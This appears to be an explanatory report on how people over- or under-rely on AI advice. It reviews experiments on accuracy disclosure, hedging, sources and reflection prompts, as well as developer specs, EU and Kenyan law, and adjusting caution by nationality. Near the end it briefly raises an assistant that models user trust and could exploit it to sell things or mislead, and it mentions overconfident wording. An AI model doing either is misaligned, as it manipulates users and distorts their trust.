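| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

When people were not told how accurate an AI adviser was, they followed a poor adviser about as often as a good one. On average, they expected the AI to be right 60% of the time, so disclosing its accuracy lowered reliance on the two weaker advisers and hardly affected reliance on the best one.

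The effect on switching is more convincing than the effect on accuracy. With the worst adviser, participants finished with 26% of their answers right when its accuracy was hidden and 25% when it was disclosed. The five-point loss appears only because participants who weren't shown the AI's accuracy started out more accurate themselves (about 31% against 25%), and they made their first guesses before seeing anything about the AI.

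Disclosure also did not reduce underreliance. Participants with the best adviser were right about 37% of the time alone and 46–48% of the time after seeing its guesses, but would have scored 60% by always following it. They rated their confidence in their own guesses at about 60%, far above their accuracy and about equal to the adviser's, so knowing how good it was gave them little reason to defer to it.

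Disclosing an AI's accuracy could still suit countries with high reported trust, because it should reduce reliance only among people who expect too much of the system. But the accuracy figure has to apply to the task at hand. Participants learned the AI's accuracy on the transcripts in front of them, whereas a company usually has only an average from a test. A Yoruba speaker who saw a small model's English score might trust it more than before, even though it is probably less accurate in Yoruba.

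### Expressed doubt, sources and prompts to think

A chatbot can also express doubt about individual answers, and the best-known wording is *I'm not sure, but ...*. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that such wording makes people less likely to accept wrong answers, although the effect depends on the phrasing. The wording did not make the AI helpful overall in that experiment, which used medical questions. As Yazan and colleagues describe it, people with AI help were less accurate overall than people without it, even though they could search the web.

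General warnings seem to make people accept less AI advice without improving their judgement of it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from pictures. The experiment compared a permanent disclaimer, highlighting that showed which words were uncertain, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but the methods generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

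*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises another experiment, in which explanations made people rely more on answers whether they were right or wrong, while citing sources reduced overreliance. But few people may open those sources. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the chatbot always supplied links, but the linked pages made up only about 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants visited.

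Asking users to reflect before they accept an answer may reduce overreliance. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) tested this with 108 people who chose meals for someone with diabetes. Participants answered each of 20 questions first alone, then after seeing the AI's suggestion, and finally with one of six kinds of support, such as AI-written questions about the suggestion.

The unsupported suggestion was slightly more persuasive when it was wrong than when it was right. Participants gave up 94 of their 203 initially right answers (46%) when the AI was wrong, and corrected 200 of their 481 initially wrong answers (42%) when it was right. Showing the AI's confidence significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.004), but the reflective questions did not (p = 0.30).

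With only 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect of the questions. Its findings on explanations are harder to use because, according to the abstract, text explanations improved decisions, but according to the results section, visual ones did. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that other features designed to make people think have reduced overreliance, and the ten-second pause worked in a similar way. A pause is easier to test than a set of questions, though people who use a chatbot dozens of times a day would soon resent it.

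### What developers can train and test

If a model earns a reward only for being right, it gains nothing by hedging, because "definitely B" and "probably B" earn the same. Developers can instead reward wording that matches accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues paid participants for honest confidence ratings with a formula that would serve the purpose. Slightly rounded, it is

reward = 1 − (1 − p)² if the answer is right, and 1 − p² if it is wrong

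where *p* is the stated confidence. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of question. If it writes "definitely", and readers take that to mean 95%, it earns 0.64 on average. If it writes "probably", and readers take that to mean 60%, it earns 0.76, which is the most it can get without becoming more accurate.

Japanese speakers were more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, so a translated "probably" may not convey the same doubt. Developers would need to ask native speakers of each language how likely they think an answer is to be right after each phrase, and then measure the model's accuracy separately in each language. Microsoft's design guidance more generally advises designers to match the certainty of the wording to the system's performance, and warns that overly certain language inflates users' expectations.

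Companies could also test how people react to a model before releasing it. Suppose one version is wrong on 6% of questions and users accept 80% of its wrong answers, while another is wrong on 8% but is worded more cautiously, so users accept only half of its wrong answers. Per 1,000 questions, users accept 48 wrong answers from the more accurate version and 40 from the less accurate one. An accuracy test alone would not show this difference, though the less accurate version is not necessarily better, since its cautious wording might also lead users to reject some right answers.

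Where a model is less accurate in one language, a developer can require more evidence before the model presents an answer as certain. In the earlier example based on open models, a single confidence cut-off for all languages let through nearly twice as many errors in Swahili as in English. A stricter cut-off for Swahili would reduce those errors, but if the service withheld every answer below it, users would also lose many correct ones. They would lose less if the service showed those answers with a clear statement of doubt.

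### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties" in October 2025, which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. In August 2026, it added another called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

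Emotional reliance is a different problem from accepting wrong answers, and OpenAI's Model Spec guards against it more firmly. "Respect real-world ties" is a root-level rule, so no developer or user can override it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" in the February 2025 version as only a guideline, the lowest level of authority. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since then.

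OpenAI also has commercial reasons to keep caveats short. In March 2026, it announced that GPT-5.3 Instant would produce fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing". Removing a disclaimer that appears under every answer probably does users no harm, because it doesn't help them decide which answers to check, but they would lose a useful warning if the disclaimer appeared mainly under wrong answers.

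Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it uses to train Claude. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) accept that people will often depend on AI, as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, but want that trust to respond to whether the source is reliable. This is close to the idea of trust calibration. They also don't want Claude to encourage reliance that a person would not endorse on reflection, so someone who wants working code and has no wish to learn programming can still rely on Claude to write it.

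Under the constitution, Claude should be "calibrated", which an explanation quoted in *Model Integrity and Character* defines as basing uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes Anthropic as setting a high standard of honesty because people need to be able to trust what AIs tell them as the systems become more capable and influential.

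Both documents state aims, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target rather than a claim that models already behave this way. Anthropic's analysis found that Claude's replies leaned more towards polished confidence in Indonesian than in Dutch, so a developer can't assume that one written standard produces the same behaviour in every language.

### What clinics, schools and businesses can do

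An organisation that deploys a model can test it on real questions from its own users. It should keep their spelling mistakes and mixed languages, because clean translations can make a model seem more accurate than it is. If the true error rate is around 10%, grading about 400 randomly chosen answers would estimate it to within three percentage points. A clinic chain could feasibly do this for each of its main languages, though it would need to grade far more answers to measure rare and dangerous errors.

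Warnings work best when they are rare enough that people keep reading them. Even though Penda's pop-ups were selective, many clinicians ignored good warnings until managers and colleagues discussed the warnings with them in person, so an organisation has to budget for supervision as well as software.

Human experts can catch some of the remaining errors if the service sends them the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose a health line answers 1,000 questions a day, 60 of them wrongly, and its nurses have time to review 50. A random 50 would contain three wrong answers on average. If the 50 answers with the lowest confidence are wrong 40% of the time, the nurses would catch 20. This only works if the model's confidence helps predict which answers are wrong in the caller's language, and the model will still have high confidence in some of the other 40 wrong answers.

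Training people to check answers is probably more useful than training them to be suspicious. In the data from Yazan and colleagues, people who were one standard deviation more familiar with AI and chatbots had about 50% higher odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong, and did not do clearly worse when it was right. People who thought a question was harder for the chatbot did much better when it was wrong and much worse when it was right. But participants rated their own familiarity, and the experiment did not train anyone. In Pakistan, doctors who had received 20 hours of training still did worse when given flawed advice.

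Checking also has to be easy and affordable. Yazan and colleagues put a web search button beside every question, but 63 of their 199 participants never opened an ordinary web page. People with a slow connection, or who pay for each megabyte, would presumably check even less. It may help to include the information needed for checking in the answer. A chatbot that recommends a dose could also state the maximum for the patient's weight and cite the page of the printed national guideline, so a nurse can check the dose against it without going online.

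A follow-up question by text message uses very little data. People who sent the chatbot more messages or consulted another AI source were somewhat more accurate, but these are only correlations. Two models may also make the same mistake, especially in a language with little training data.

### Article 14 and a Kenyan comparison

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education, lending and medicine, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

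Awareness is a modest requirement, given that training and disclaimers have achieved little in some experiments. The article doesn't set a maximum rate of overreliance or require anyone to measure one. It also covers much less than the surveys of trust do, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and a chatbot that helps a student with an essay usually isn't one. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

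In Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, section 35 of the Data Protection Act of 2019 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the person affected, who can ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision that isn't based solely on automated processing. Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 contains a similar right.

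These laws protect people from decisions made with no human involved, but overreliance is a problem when a human is involved and adds nothing. A loan officer who approves whatever the software recommends has formally made the decision, so the Kenyan right may not apply, whereas Article 14 does address that situation. However, the Kenyan law gives the affected person a way to respond to a bad decision, while Article 14 applies only to the people who build and operate the system.

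### Whether to adjust behaviour by nationality

A developer could go further and make a chatbot more cautious for users in India or Nigeria than for users in Norway. One argument for this is that overreliance may be riskier in India and Nigeria, where reported trust is higher, small models make more mistakes in some local languages, and a person who follows bad medical advice may live far from a doctor who could help. A chatbot also has to respond to new users before it has any other information about them, and a country average is at least some information. Srinivasan and Thomason note that people in other countries may respond differently from their British and American participants.

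The weakest step in this argument is from trust to overreliance. No published experiment appears to have compared how often people in lower-income and rich countries accept wrong AI advice. In the drone experiment, Indian participants followed an AI's recommendations about as often as those from OECD countries. In the Kenyan clinics, the larger problem was that clinicians ignored good warnings, so making them more cautious towards AI might have made care worse.

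Even if average overreliance differed between countries, nationality would be a crude way to find the people at risk. Suppose countries A and B each have 1,000 users, and 30% of users in A and 20% in B overrely heavily. One policy warns everyone in country A. Another warns people in both countries whose behaviour looks risky, using a detector that identifies half of the heavy overreliers and wrongly flags a fifth of everyone else.

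| | Users warned | Heavy overreliers among them | Users warned without need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn everyone in country A | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Warn by observed behaviour | 550 | 250 | 300 |

This detector is poor. Its combined score is about 0.48, and Srinivasan and Thomason's best trust estimates reached 0.50 on the same scale. It still reaches almost as many heavy overreliers as the nationality policy, with a little over half the warnings. The nationality policy also misses all 200 heavy overreliers in country B.

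Unneeded warnings make an assistant less useful. If a Nigerian doctor gets a slower, more hesitant assistant than a Norwegian doctor, she loses useful help because of how other Nigerians answered a survey. She could reasonably call that stereotyping. Deciding that adults in one country can't handle a plain answer that adults elsewhere receive is also paternalistic. The loss would be greatest where human experts are scarce, which is also where the case for extra caution seemed strongest.

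Some adjustments for location are uncontroversial. A chatbot should give a user in Nairobi Kenyan emergency numbers and drug names, and account for the city's altitude when interpreting a blood oxygen reading. These changes make the answer more accurate without relying on assumptions about the user's character.

The alternatives to nationality are easier to justify because each relates more directly to the risk of harm.

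| Basis for adjusting | Reason to use it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Developers can measure accuracy and how people read expressions of doubt | Speakers of some languages get a more hesitant product |
| Task | Models are more accurate at some tasks than others | One conversation can mix several tasks |
| Stakes | Serious harm justifies more checking | The chatbot may not know what the user will do with the answer |
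| Observed behaviour | It concerns the individual user | It requires monitoring, and current methods are inaccurate |
| Nationality | It is available before the first message | It says little about the individual |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Developers and employers can act on all three without knowing which country users come from. Humanlike design may be a partial exception, since Brazilians and Japanese people seemed to react to it differently, but that evidence is exploratory.

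Adjusting a model's caution by language relies on its measured accuracy in that language, though it can look like adjusting by nationality because most Yoruba speakers are Nigerian. A Nigerian who writes in English would get the same treatment as an American, and developers can remove the extra caution for Yoruba as soon as the model improves. A more accurate model would still serve Yoruba speakers better than hedging.

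Adjusting interventions to people's observed behaviour raises a privacy problem. A system that can detect when someone trusts it too much could use the same information to sell them something. Srinivasan and Thomason say that people should know when an assistant is modelling their trust, and they oppose using such models to mislead anyone. By that standard, one of their own test conditions, in which people with low trust were falsely told that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds, would be a poor choice for a real product. It also did not reduce underreliance.
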